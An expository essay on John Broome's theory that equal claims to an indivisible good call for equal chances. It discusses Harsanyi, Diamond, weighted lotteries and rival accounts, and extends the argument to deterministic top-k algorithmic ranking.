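# Equal Chances for Indivisible Goods: Broome's Theory of Fair Lotteries and Its Extension to Algorithmic Ranking

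## One good and several people with a claim to it

A fair lottery is a way to decide who receives a good when several people have an equal claim to it and there is not enough for all of them. The standard case is a hospital with one donated kidney and two patients who are alike in every relevant respect: they need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (Borah 2019) lists public housing, school places, US green cards and kidney transplants among the goods that institutions have allocated by lottery. A lottery still leaves one patient without a kidney, and philosophers and economists have disagreed for decades about what, if anything, the draw adds. The same question now arises for computer programs that rank applicants, borrowers or patients by score and always choose from the top of the list.

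The patients are Ada, number 104, and Ben, number 219, and everyone at the hospital can see the numbers. The kidney is an *indivisible good*, one that loses its value if it is divided, and a job is indivisible in much the same way. Each patient has a claim to the kidney, in a sense that Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* takes from the philosopher John Broome. A *claim* is a reason for a person to receive a good that is also a duty others owe to that person. If Ada's recovery would please her employer, that may be a reason to treat her, but it isn't part of her claim, because nobody owes it to Ada to please her employer.

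The hospital could use a *deterministic rule*, which always gives the same result for the same inputs. Under the rule "Give the kidney to the patient with the lower number", Ada wins however many times the hospital repeats the decision. A *stochastic rule* gives people probabilities of selection and draws the result at random, as a coin toss does.

Random draws are hard to carry out, and the political theorist Jon Elster collected examples of failure in his 1987 lectures, *Taming Chance*. The 1940 US draft lottery used serial numbers from 1 to 9,000, but no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Poor mixing spoiled the 1970 draft lottery in a similar way. The rest of this report assumes that the hospital's coin is fair.

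### Three ways to decide

The hospital has a third option besides the patient numbers and the coin, which is to give the kidney to nobody.

| Rule | Ada's chance beforehand | Ben's chance beforehand | Distribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower patient number | 1 | 0 | Ada has the kidney, Ben has nothing |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | One patient has the kidney, the other has nothing |
| Give it to nobody | 0 | 0 | Neither has anything |

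One can judge each rule by its outcome or by the chances it gives people. *Fairness in outcome* is how far the final distribution satisfies claims in proportion to their strength. *Fairness in chances* is how far people's chances of receiving the good match the strength of their claims. Economists often call the first view "ex post" (after the event) and the second "ex ante" (before it).

Ada's and Ben's claims are equally strong, so the outcome is perfectly fair only if both get the same. Under both the patient-number rule and the toss, only one of them gets the kidney, so the outcomes are equally unfair. The rules differ only in that the toss gave Ben the same chance as Ada, while the patient-number rule gave him none.

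Awkwardly, giving the kidney to nobody turns out to be perfectly fair on both counts. Piller accepts this and compares it with the familiar point that equality can be achieved by levelling down. The case against throwing the kidney away rests on other reasons, such as the Pareto principle, by which a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. So the hospital has to consider more than fairness. Once it decides not to waste the kidney, an equal outcome is impossible, and it can only choose between the toss and some way of simply picking a patient.

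Equal chances are a poor substitute where an equal outcome is available. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2022), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations*, illustrate this with two people and two equally valuable items. A lottery in which the winner takes both items gives each person the same chance, but it is plainly worse than giving each person one item. With only one item, someone must go without, and a lottery is then an improvement, at least before the draw, because both people have a chance. This fits most people's sense that drawing lots is appropriate when two patients need the same kidney, but hardly when there are two identical kidneys.

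### Why welfare economics saw no value in the toss

The dominant tradition in welfare economics, the part of economics that ranks social arrangements by how well people fare in them, gave no weight to the difference in chances. This view comes from an argument that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each individual's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, that society's ranking of options does too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that the social value of an option is a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. Utilitarianism also ranks options by a sum of utilities, so the result looked like a proof of utilitarianism from modest premises, although economists have disputed whether it is one.

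Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Each possible final outcome has a utility number, and the value of a gamble is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a nontechnical statement of the theory. One of its axioms is *independence*. If one prospect is better than another, it remains better when the same chance of a third prospect is mixed into both.

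Independence implies that the toss adds no value. Suppose that giving the kidney to Ada and giving it to Ben are equally good. Giving it to Ada for certain is the same as tossing a coin and giving it to her whether it lands heads or tails. If we replace Ada with Ben on tails, we get a fair toss between them. By independence, this replacement doesn't change the value of the gamble, because it exchanges one outcome for an equally good one. The fair toss is therefore exactly as good as giving the kidney straight to Ada. In general, a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either one.

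A calculation gives the same result. Suppose each patient has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and the two patients count equally. Let (1, 0) be the outcome in which Ada gets the kidney and (0, 1) the outcome in which Ben does. Each outcome has a total utility of 1, so a fair coin toss has an expected total of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. A biased draw that gives Ada nine chances in ten has the same expected total, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.

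Harsanyi's second argument for the same result makes the indifference easier to sympathise with. In it, an impartial observer is about to become one of the two patients, with an even chance of being either. Under the patient-number rule, not knowing which patient they will be already gives the observer an even chance of the kidney, so their prospect is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or ½. Under the toss, either patient has a half chance of the kidney, so the observer's prospect is also ½. As Borah works it out, the observer has no reason to prefer one method to the other.

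The economist Peter Diamond raised the objection in a 1967 comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. He argued that the toss is better than giving the good to Ada outright, because it is fair. The two final outcomes may be equally good, but the toss gives Ben the same chance as Ada, and giving her the good outright leaves him with none. If Diamond is right, society's preferences should not obey the independence axiom, and Harsanyi's derivation loses one of its premises. Bradley and Stefansson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, call Diamond's judgement common and say it undermines one of the best-known arguments for utilitarianism.

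The two men disagreed about whether the value of an outcome can depend on what might have happened instead. Replacing Ada with Ben on the tails side is harmless only if the value of the outcome on each side of the coin doesn't depend on the other. Diamond's judgement implies that it does. When the coin lands heads and Ben loses, whether the hospital treated him properly still depends in part on whether he would have won on tails.

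Harsanyi did not concede, and in a 1975 paper he asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature", which has already distributed health, talent and luck at random. He imagined a government that could use genetic engineering to reshuffle everybody's genes by lot. Few people would think the new allocation morally better than the one nature produced, so randomising does not seem to be valuable in itself.

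A related worry is that if equal claims justify tossing a coin, then once Ada has won, the same reasoning seems to justify ignoring the result and tossing again. If this were repeated forever, nobody would get the kidney.

The economists Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer both points, and they do it with a formula that can stand in for Harsanyi's sum. They drop independence at the level of society and put two other conditions in its place. One asks for less than independence does: if two options are equally good, a draw with odds of one third to two thirds must be as good as the same draw with the odds reversed. The other contradicts independence outright: if two options are equally good but some people prefer one while others prefer the other, an even draw between them must be strictly better than either. Together with conditions close to Harsanyi's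 others, these imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. In the simplest version for two people with expected utilities *a* and *b*,

W = A(a² + b²) + 2ab,

where A is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The closer A comes to 1, the closer the ranking comes to Harsanyi's. With A set at ½, the kidney case looks like this:

| Rule | Expected utilities (Ada, Ben) | Harsanyi's sum | Quadratic formula, A = ½ |
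|---|---|---|---|
| Lower patient number | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Draw with odds of 9 to 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Fair toss | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Give it to nobody | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula also deals with the problem of endless tossing. Suppose Ada wins the first toss and the hospital considers a second. Judged from before the first toss, a policy of tossing again whenever Ada wins gives Ben three chances in four, which lowers W to about 0.69. Tossing again whoever wins keeps the odds even and gains nothing. Epstein and Segal also argue in ordinary moral terms that the two patients had equal rights to the kidney before the toss but not after it, so the argument for a toss no longer applies.

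Epstein and Segal reply similarly to the argument about genes. Nature's draw was a lottery, at least from a standpoint before anyone's birth, and a second one adds nothing. This reply is less conclusive, because if accidents of birth and illness count as a draw already held, someone could say that Ada and Ben have had theirs too, and that the hospital may as well go by patient number. Epstein and Segal grant that their model leaves open when to start counting. The formula assumes an answer to the moral question of whether Ada's and Ben's claims are equal now, when the kidney arrives. The theorem does show that a person can hold Diamond's view consistently, which Harsanyi's objections had put in doubt. It does not prove that tossing a coin is fair, since the preference for an even draw is one of its premises.

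A more conciliatory response keeps expected utility theory and redescribes the outcomes. "Ada has the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ada has the kidney because of her number" would then be different outcomes with different values, and the toss could be preferred without violating independence. This response needs an account of what fairness contributes and why, which the formal theory does not supply. Broome's account, that equal claims call for equal chances, is the most developed attempt to provide one.

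Borah instead looks for the value of the toss in people's own preferences. Ada might prefer a draw that gave Ben a one in ten chance of the kidney to a guarantee of getting it herself. Evidence for such preferences comes from experiments in which a player cannot share a sum of money but can give another player a chance of receiving all of it. A significant portion of players gave some chance away, about one in ten on average. This gives Diamond some support, though choices about money in a laboratory are very different from choices about a kidney, and the average chance given away was far below an even split.

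### Scores, rankings and cutoffs

A hospital, employer or lender usually chooses among many people who differ in many ways, rather than between two who are exactly alike, and it may use an algorithm to rank them.

The algorithm starts with a record for each person, which for a kidney patient might hold age, blood type and years on dialysis. A formula turns the record into a single number, the *score*. Sometimes experts write the formula by hand, with so many points for each year of waiting. Sometimes a computer fits it to past cases, so that the score predicts something the organisation cares about, such as how long a transplant will last. The program then sorts people from highest score to lowest and gives the k available goods to the first k people, a procedure known as *top-k selection*. The program selects everyone whose score is at or above the *cutoff*. When the number of goods is fixed,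 the cutoff is the score of the last person to receive one. A lender with no fixed number of loans can instead choose the cutoff first and lend to everyone who reaches it.

Suppose two kidneys are available for four patients, who have scores of 88, 81, 80 and 62. The cutoff is 81, so the patient with 80 misses by one point, and will miss again every time somebody runs the program on the same records. The four patients have chances of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The size of the gaps between their scores doesn't affect these chances, so the patient with 80 has the same chance as the patient with 62.

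Top-k selection is therefore a deterministic rule, like the rule about patient numbers, however elaborate the scoring formula. Unlike a patient number, a good score reflects something relevant to who should receive the kidney. But this advantage disappears when people are alike in all relevant respects. Ada and Ben have the same relevant facts in their records, so a formula that uses only those facts gives them the same score, and the program must break the tie somehow. Many sorting routines leave tied entries in their original order. If the hospital's file lists patients by number, Ada gets the kidney, and the program has applied the patient-number rule without anybody having chosen it. If the formula instead uses some trivial difference between them and scores one at 80.2 and the other at 80.1, the higher scorer is just as certain to get the kidney.

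Scoring does not require any of this. Advocates of randomised selection propose keeping the scores but replacing the final step with a random draw whose odds depend on the scores.

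## Broome's view: equal claims call for equal chances

Anyone who wants to add chance to a ranking for the sake of fairness has to explain how chance can make a selection fairer. The best-known explanation is Broome's, which he worked out in two articles. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires a random choice among the candidates for a scarce good. Broome (1991), in *Fairness*, fitted the answer into a general theory. Applied to Ada and Ben, the argument goes like this:

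1. Ada and Ben each have a claim to the kidney because they need it, and their claims are equally strong.
2. Fairness is comparative. It concerns how far we satisfy one person's claim relative to other people's, and it requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims therefore require equal satisfaction.
3. With one kidney between them, the hospital can satisfy the claims equally only by satisfying neither, which is why withholding the kidney is the only perfectly fair option.
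4. Saving a life usually matters more than being perfectly fair, so the hospital should use the kidney and accept some unfairness.
5. Giving somebody a chance is itself a way of treating that person. If Ada and Ben have the same chance, the hospital has treated them equally in that respect, although only one of them ends up with the kidney.
6. A fair toss is therefore less fair than withholding the kidney and fairer than simply picking a patient. It also saves as many lives as picking does, so the hospital should toss.

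Broome starts from the common judgement that a toss would be fair, not from a deeper principle, and argues that his theory explains this judgement better than any rival he knows. Piller regards this as the main argument for the theory. The theory is therefore open to challenge both from other explanations of the same judgement and from cases where its verdicts look wrong.

### Why a utilitarian cannot explain the toss

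*The Fairness of Lotteries* (Veldhuijzen, 2022) lists four practical advantages of lotteries that Broome recognises, all of which a utilitarian can count as good consequences. A draw is cheap and quick, and it spares doctors the strain of judging who should live. Losers may find bad luck easier to accept than a verdict that they were less worthy. A draw also makes it harder for whoever is in charge to favour a friend.

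Broome thinks none of these advantages makes a lottery fair. Giving the kidney to the patient with the lower number is just as cheap as a toss and just as painless for the doctors, and it leaves little room for favouritism once the hospital has issued the numbers. These advantages give the hospital a reason to stop deliberating, but no reason to give Ben a chance.

A lottery is more than a remedy for ignorance. Broome asks how a decision by lot could ever be better than a decision by an expert. Piller explains that an expert who knew everything about the candidates and also understood fairness would hold a lottery too.

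That leaves the toss as a way of breaking ties. Someone who can't choose between two restaurants may toss a coin, but not to be fair to the restaurants. For a utilitarian, the toss between Ada and Ben is likewise a harmless way to decide when the totals are equal, and any other harmless way would do.

A tie-breaker is also useless unless there is a tie, and Broome points out that in practice the considerations for and against two people never balance exactly. In Wu's (2022) *Fairness as comparative desert*, Karl and Carla are the same age and need the same kidney, but Carla would live three days longer with it than Karl. A utilitarian has to give it to Carla outright. Wu, like most people, finds three days too little to justify denying Karl any chance.

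Broome argues that if lotteries were right only in exact ties, the slightest difference between two people would outweigh the fairness a lottery brings, and fairness is too important for that. Piller thinks this is a good argument but admits that it will not persuade an opponent who denies that a lottery is fair in such cases. It still shows how much a defender of lotteries concedes by treating them only as tie-breakers.

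### What a claim is

Broome distinguishes three kinds of reasons for giving a good to a particular person, and Wu illustrates each. The first is utilitarian. If a parent wins a laptop and can give it to a son who would play games on it or a daughter who is learning to program and could write a game he would enjoy too, giving it to the daughter would produce more benefit. The second is what philosophers call a side-constraint. If two people are lost in a desert with one bottle of water, which one of them bought the day before, the buyer's right to it directly settles what the other may do, however thirsty the other is. The third is a claim. If a child of seven and a teenager of eighteen survive a shipwreck with one life-preserver, the child needs it more, and Wu takes that need to be a claim.

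A claim differs from a utilitarian reason because it is owed to somebody. Veldhuijzen borrows a comparison with debt from Lazenby's *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (2014). A debtor who has to feed her children first may be right not to repay her creditor, but she still owes the money. In the same way, the hospital may have excellent reasons to give the kidney to Ada, but Ben still has his claim afterwards. A claim differs from a side-constraint because it does not by itself settle who gets the good. Two patients can both have a claim to one kidney, but if each had a right that settled who gets it, the hospital would be at an impasse.

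Broome's main illustration of the difference is a group that must send one of its members on a mission that will probably kill whoever goes. The candidates are alike except that one has special talents and would do the job better, although she is no more likely to survive. The good to be distributed is staying behind. If the mission must go perfectly, Broome accepts that this need overrides fairness and the group should send her. If anybody could do the job well enough, he thinks it would be unfair to send her because of her talents, and the group should draw lots. Her talents are a reason to let the others stay behind, but the group does not owe it to them, because "the other candidates' lack of talent gives them no claim" (Broome, quoted in Veldhuijzen).

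Giving extra weight to people's needs would not help a utilitarian avoid this result, because everyone in the group has the same need to stay alive. Talent would still decide the choice, and the talented candidate would go every time. To explain what she can complain about, we have to separate the question of whose claim is stronger from the question of which choice does the most good.

Wu points out that Broome does not say why the members of the group have a claim to stay behind, or against whom they have it. Wu finds it natural to picture soldiers and a commander, but is unsure whether a commander owes soldiers the sort of fair treatment that a doctor owes patients. If a doctor with one pill for two equally sick patients gives it to one of them without tossing a coin, the other can complain, but if a donor with two lottery tickets gives both to Oxfam and none to Care, another charity,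 Care has no complaint. Wu attributes the difference to the doctor's role, which brings a duty to treat patients fairly, and concludes that Broome's theory cannot distinguish the two cases.

That conclusion seems too strong. Broome can say that the donor owes Care nothing, so Care has no claim and the question of fairness doesn't arise. But to say so he must rely on our ordinary judgement about who owes what to whom, since he has no general theory of where claims come from. He mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude as possible sources and leaves the list open. Not every need creates a claim. Piller points out that if he needs an onion for his dinner, very few people owe him one, though a neighbour he has helped might.

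Broome's theory also leaves open what a claim is a claim *to*. If sick people have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim to a kidney than an old one. If their claim is to medical treatment, age makes no difference. Anyone who applies the theory must settle this first, because the two descriptions lead to different decisions. It was easy to judge Ada's and Ben's claims equal only because the two patients were alike in everything.

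### How much fairness is worth

Broome holds that claims give rise to two requirements: "they should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied proportionally". Only the second is a requirement of fairness. If the hospital had two kidneys, giving Ada and Ben one each would be no fairer than throwing both away. The hospital should still hand them out, because claims ought to be satisfied, but that is a separate moral demand. When the two demands conflict, somebody has to weigh one against the other.

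Fairness has to be weighed against the good at stake at two points, and a lottery is required only if it survives both. The first is whether to distribute the good at all. A kidney should obviously go to someone, but Piller describes cases where the answer isn't obvious. Suppose two children want different family outings and their parents offer to draw lots. The children may refuse because each would rather stay at home than watch the other win. On Broome's theory they have a point, since staying at home is perfectly fair and the draw is not. Two firms competing for one public resource might likewise prefer that neither get it. In such cases the good at stake may be too small to justify the unfairness of any unequal outcome, even one reached by lot.

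The other point comes when a lottery would do less good than a direct choice. This cannot happen with Ada and Ben, since one kidney saves one person however the hospital chooses, but in the mission a draw risks a worse performance. In *Fairness versus doing the most good*, Broome (1994) discussed a real example of this conflict, Oregon's plan to ration health care. As Veldhuijzen explains it, the plan aimed to maximise years of life, counting years lived with disability or poor health for less. If a disabled and an able-bodied person came to a hospital with similar injuries after a car crash, treating the able-bodied person would therefore score higher. Broome thought it would still be unfair to refuse the disabled person treatment.

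The conflict is sharpest in the choice between saving one person and saving five. The philosopher Frances Kamm had described three procedures for making this choice and considered each of them fair. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, rejected her arguments for all three and held that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin. He added that you should nevertheless save the five without tossing a coin, because the greater good of doing so overrides fairness.

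The table includes one compromise, in which each of the six people has one ticket in a draw and the rescuer saves the winner's whole group.

| Procedure | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between the groups | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| One ticket per person | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

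All six claims are equally strong, so equal chances mean the same chance for each person. Among the procedures that save anybody, only the coin toss provides that. But it saves two fewer people on average than going straight to the five, which Broome considers too great a loss. Rejecting the only fair procedure is consistent as long as fairness is only one of the things that matter.

Broome's theory gives no formula for weighing equal treatment against the number of lives saved. When one person's life is set against two, tossing a coin saves 1.5 people on average, while rescuing the two directly saves two. The theory doesn't settle whether treating all three people equally is worth that half a life, and Piller says that each situation has to be judged on its merits. A critic can fairly complain that this leaves the hard cases open, but a theory that set a fixed rate would be much harder to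 believe.

Other philosophers want the numbers to affect the odds, so that the larger group has a better chance but the one person still has some chance. The simplest such procedure is the draw with one ticket per person. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, examine the more elaborate ones. They call all of them weighted lotteries, although here the weights come from the size of the groups and every claim is equally strong. They distinguish comparative fairness, which is how people's claims fare relative to one another, from absolute fairness, which is how many claims the rescuer satisfies in total. Broome would call only the comparative kind fairness.

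Tank and colleagues ask how much absolute fairness such a lottery must deliver, and they give counterexamples to the answers others have suggested. Suppose that 1,000 people need rescue, and a rescuer can save either of two groups of 500 or any two people. Jens Timmermann's lottery draws one person and then draws again among those who could be saved as well. After the first draw, 499 of the remaining 999 people belong to the winner's group of 500, so the chance of saving 500 is just under one half. The philosopher Gerard Vong called that deeply implausible and proposed a lottery that raises the chance to two in three. But Tank and colleagues calculate that if the rescuer can save any three people instead of any two, the chance under Vong's lottery falls to about one in four.

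Overlapping groups produce stranger results. Suppose any three of four people can be rescued together, while two others can be rescued only as a pair. If all six count equally, the pair has two chances in six. The remaining four sixths must be split evenly among the four possible trios, because nothing distinguishes them, so each trio has one chance in six, half that of the smaller group. Tank and colleagues conclude that no minimum standard of the usual kind will work for every case. They propose treating absolute fairness as a matter of degree, and suggest that one possible measure is the average number saved divided by the largest number who could be saved at once. For one against five, the coin toss scores 0.6 on this measure and the draw with one ticket each scores 0.87.

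These difficulties do not affect Broome's view, because on it the number of people on each side affects whether the rescuer holds a lottery, not the lottery's odds. However, this means the one person can have only a half chance or none. Someone who thinks the one should have *some* chance against five will find the ticket draw more attractive, but it has the problems that Tank and colleagues describe.

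### What "surrogate satisfaction" means

The claim that equal chances are a way of treating people equally has caused more confusion than any other part of the theory, partly because of a phrase of Broome's. In the 1991 article he wrote that a lottery gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". In *From Choice to Chance?*, Tim Henning takes this to mean that a chance is a substitute for the good and partly satisfies a claim when the good itself has run out. He objects that having a chance of a kidney does not amount to having a kidney to some degree. Piller replies that Henning has mistaken Broome's theory for a rival explanation of why lotteries are fair, namely that they share out the good in the form of chances.

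On Piller's reading, the toss partly satisfies the demand of fairness but does nothing to satisfy anybody's claim. Fairness requires the hospital to treat equal claims equally, and it can do so in how it chooses while failing to do so in who gets the kidney. This is true whether or not a chance is itself a good thing to have. Piller supports this reading with a passage from Broome's 1984 article, where Broome calls random selection a way of "treating them equally to a degree" and says that its shortcoming is the remaining inequality of treatment, not that some people go without.

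If a chance partly satisfies a claim, Ben has received something towards his claim to a kidney even though he lost the toss. On Piller's reading, the toss improved only the comparison between him and Ada, so his claim is as strong and as unmet as it was before.

Piller's reading is a little strained as an account of what Broome wrote. Broome ends the same passage in the 1991 article by saying that the lottery helps only if a chance counts as "a surrogate satisfaction of her claim". Piller takes this to mean that a chance is a relevant way of treating someone who has a claim, but it is also reasonable to take the words at face value. Still, Piller's version of the argument is better, because it doesn't depend on the doubtful idea that losing a fair draw leaves you with something.

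It leaves open which kinds of equal treatment are relevant. The hospital could send Ada and Ben identical letters of sympathy before giving Ada the kidney, and nobody would think this made the decision fairer. Presumably a chance is different because it is a chance of getting the kidney, which both have a claim to, whereas a letter doesn't affect who gets it. Broome and Piller treat this as evident, but sceptics like Henning do not, and arguing about the word "surrogate" will not settle the disagreement.

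Someone who disagrees with Broome on other points can still accept his view of equal claims. Lazenby, for instance, disagrees with him about how to weigh chances against outcomes, holding that any fairness a lottery adds can never make up for a less fair outcome. But the toss and the patient-number rule produce equally unfair outcomes, so Lazenby also ranks the toss ahead.

New claimants raise a different problem. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* discusses a case of Vong's in which two sailors fall into the sea and the ship has only one buoy. The crew draw lots and the second sailor wins, but just before they throw the buoy, two more sailors fall in. Vong says that Broome's account would require another lottery. Unlike a loser who asks for a second toss, the newcomers have had no chance. But if sailors kept falling in, every arrival would call for another draw. At some point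 the crew would have to throw the buoy, and Broome would presumably justify that as he justifies using the kidney, by the good of saving somebody.

### Treating everyone equally badly

If fairness is purely comparative, treating people equally badly is never unfair to them. The philosophers Brad Hooker and Ben Saunders think this is a mistake, and that fairness also requires us to satisfy claims. Wu recounts two of Hooker's cases. In the first, someone owes Gertrude and Harold £10 each, has only £10, and burns it. Broome has to call this fair, while Hooker thinks fairness requires paying them £5 each. In the second, the debts are £10 and £20, and the debtor could pay both in full but pays £5 and £10. Each creditor receives half of what they are owed, but Hooker still thinks the debtor has not been fair.

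Piller considers a strong form of the objection. He imagines marking his students' essays by throwing dice. The marks look reasonable and every student is treated the same way, yet he would keep the system secret because students who found out might well question its fairness. He replies that they could rightly complain that he had broken the published marking criteria and failed to take their work seriously, but that these are not complaints about fairness. If he then marked one essay properly and gave it a poor mark, its author would have a new complaint, that everyone else had a chance of a lucky throw. This complaint is about how the author was treated compared with others, and Piller thinks we need a concept for it, whatever we call it.

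Piller finds the same distinction in a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during the 1968 protests at Columbia University. Morgenbesser supposedly said that the beating was unjust but not unfair, since everyone got beaten. The story is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Piller notes, some people tell it with the two words swapped. He also grants that one could equally well say that he did not treat his students fairly.

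Wu offers a better test, using criminal sentences. Suppose the minimum sentence for pickpocketing is three months, but a court gives Alex one month and Beth two. Beth can complain that Alex got off more lightly for the same crime, but not that her own sentence is too harsh, because it is more lenient than she deserves. Conversely, suppose two basket weavers who trade their work for grain get half the usual amount after a storm ruins the harvest. Both get less than they deserve, but neither has been treated unfairly. If each complaint can occur without the other, they are distinct. This also accounts for the debtor case, where Gertrude's complaint about her missing £5 would be the same if Harold did not exist.

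The hospital should toss a coin between Ada and Ben whether we use Hooker's or Broome's account of fairness. If Hooker is right, throwing the kidney away is unfair to both of them, and the toss may well be the fairest option the hospital has. If Broome is right, throwing the kidney away would be fairer than the toss, but the hospital gives up some fairness to save a life. The choice between the two accounts matters more when the good is less important than a kidney, because only on Broome's view could fairness ever be a reason to waste it.

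A different objection concerns the order of Broome's argument. Broome first asks who has a claim and how strong it is, and only then what fairness requires. In *On Fairness and Claims*, Tomlin (2012) argues that if this order is right, considerations of fairness could not help to decide who should have which claims, or show that an existing distribution of claims is unfair. Nobody could have a claim to be treated fairly, and people would not be wronged by unfair treatment. Tomlin thinks these results make it questionable that fairness is about claims in the way Broome suggests.

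Broome cannot simply add a claim to fair treatment to the list, because if it were an ordinary claim, the hospital could leave everybody's claim to fair treatment equally unsatisfied and count as perfectly fair. He does call unfairness an individual harm, in a passage from his book *Weighing Goods* that Tomlin quotes. The harm falls on the person whose claim is satisfied less than in proportion to its strength. This fits his habit of weighing fairness against other goods, but being harmed is not the same as being wronged.

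Tomlin has an example in which the order of explanation seems to run the other way. A divorced father takes his elder daughter to the zoo, while her younger sister and the girl next door stay at home. Of the two girls at home, only the sister has a complaint, yet it is hard to believe that the father owed either of them a trip to the zoo before he took the elder daughter. Broome could answer that daughters have a claim to whatever their father gives their sisters. Tomlin considers this reply, but it builds the comparison into the claim itself, so comparison no longer enters only through fairness.

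None of this undermines the kidney argument. Ada's and Ben's claims rest on their need and on the hospital's duty to its patients, and existed before anyone compared the two. The objection has more force where nobody is owed the good in advance. Wu discusses a foundation that gives grants to graduate students. No applicant has a right to a grant, and the foundation would treat nobody unfairly if it gave none. Once it has grants to give, it ought to consider every qualified applicant, and Wu attributes this duty to the foundation's role. On that account, applicants can demand fair consideration, but it remains to be shown that they have the kind of claim to the money that Ada and Ben have to the kidney.

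## Other explanations of fair lotteries, and the view that none is owed

Other philosophers share Broome's judgement that the hospital should toss a coin between Ada and Ben, but explain it differently. Some say the toss gives each patient a share of the kidney in the form of a chance. Others say it stops the doctors from choosing for a bad reason, or that it gives the hospital something decent to say to the loser. Henning doubts that the hospital owes anybody a toss, and thinks it may just pick one of the patients.

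### Sharing out the chances

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager stated the shares view in 1988. A hospital can't usefully divide a kidney between two patients, but it can give each of them half the chance of getting it, which they called "an equal division of a good that is otherwise indivisible". On this view, the coin toss follows from the ordinary rule that people with equal claims should get equal shares. The rule also explains why the odds should be even and not merely unpredictable. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, adds that the chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, since almost everyone would rather have a chance than none.

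After the toss, though, Ada has a whole kidney and Ben has nothing. If his half chance was a share of the good, it is hard to see what it did for him. Suppose that just after Ben lost, the hospital offered to cancel the result and hold another draw in which he had one chance in ten. Henning points out that Ben would then never have had an even chance, because a toss gives somebody a chance only if the result counts. Yet Ben would be delighted, and wouldn't complain that the hospital was taking back something valuable.

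People want chances, but Henning argues that this doesn't make a chance a benefit in its own right. If an organiser with one can of food for several hungry people hands out can openers before awarding the can, everyone has good reason to want an opener. It doesn't follow that this is better for them than giving one person both the can and an opener. Similarly, once there is going to be a lottery, Ben has reason to want good odds in it, but he may be no better off for there being a lottery.

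In another of his cases, Ben learns that the hospital will either toss a fair coin or save the person whose name a doctor wrote down earlier without holding a lottery. He has no idea whose name it is and thinks the two candidates equally likely. His prospect of survival is one half either way, so he has no reason to pay for the toss, and crediting the toss with an extra benefit would count the same prospect twice.

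Some people might prefer the toss because they dislike unknown odds, so Henning changes the case to make Ben sure that the paper is slightly more likely to have his name on it. If a chance in a lottery were valuable beyond the prospect of survival, it could be reasonable for Ben to choose the toss, and with it a lower probability of living, purely out of concern for his own survival, which is absurd.

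Wasserman (1996) makes a similar complaint in the title of *Let them Eat Chances*. He doubts that chances are goods to be distributed, and thinks a lottery is valuable because by holding one, the hospital expresses that it respects both patients and takes neither side. This explains why Ben might care about the toss even though it did him no good. But a toss that nobody witnesses expresses nothing, and a hospital can express respect in other ways.

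These objections defeat the idea that a chance is a portion of the kidney, but they defeat Broome only if that is what he means by "surrogate satisfaction". On Piller's reading it isn't, so Broome can agree that Ben has no selfish reason to pay for the toss and still object to the piece of paper. If the paper has Ada's name on it, the hospital has treated her claim and Ben's differently, whether or not Ben knows about it.

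### Keeping bad reasons out

The political theorist Peter Stone focuses on the person who chooses rather than the people who hope to be chosen. Writers usually defend lotteries by arguing that they help when reasons run out, that they are fair, or that they improve incentives. Stone's *Three Arguments for Lotteries* traces all three arguments to what he calls the "sanitizing effect". A draw lets someone decide without using any reasons, so bad reasons can't influence the result. A doctor who tosses a coin cannot favour Ada because she is rich or a cousin. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, adds that fairness of treatment shows only in the intentions of whoever allocates the good, not in the final allocation.

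This account doesn't need the doubtful idea that the loser has received something, and it explains why a toss is most welcome where people suspect favouritism. But it doesn't easily show that the hospital must toss, because other methods exclude bad reasons just as well. Kornhauser and Sager describe an agency that picks a random day of the year and gives the good to the person whose birthday comes next. If Ada's birthday is a week before Ben's, she wins on 358 days out of 365 and he wins on 7. As long as nobody has looked up the birthdays, prejudice can't affect the result, although the odds are far from equal.

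Henning thinks the hospital could equally well choose whoever has the next birthday, or whoever blinks next. It could also just pick, as we do when we ask a stranger in a crowded street for the time. We don't think the stranger deserves to be asked, and a doctor who picks Ada need not think she deserves to live more than Ben does.

One reply is that doctors may be prejudiced without knowing it. Henning accepts that this is a danger but argues that such prejudice would undermine lotteries too. A sexist doctor is unlikely to judge the two claims equal and only then favour Ben. The doctor will see Ada's claim as weaker from the start, and so won't toss a coin. If we can't trust doctors to pick between equal claims, we can't trust them to recognise equal claims either, and we would have to hold lotteries for everything.

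This argument goes too far. Prejudice can affect both how the doctor compares the claims and how the doctor then chooses, and a toss prevents the second even if it does nothing about the first. The comparison is also easier to check than the choice, because a doctor who says that one patient needs the kidney more has to give grounds that a colleague can examine, while a doctor who merely picks has none.

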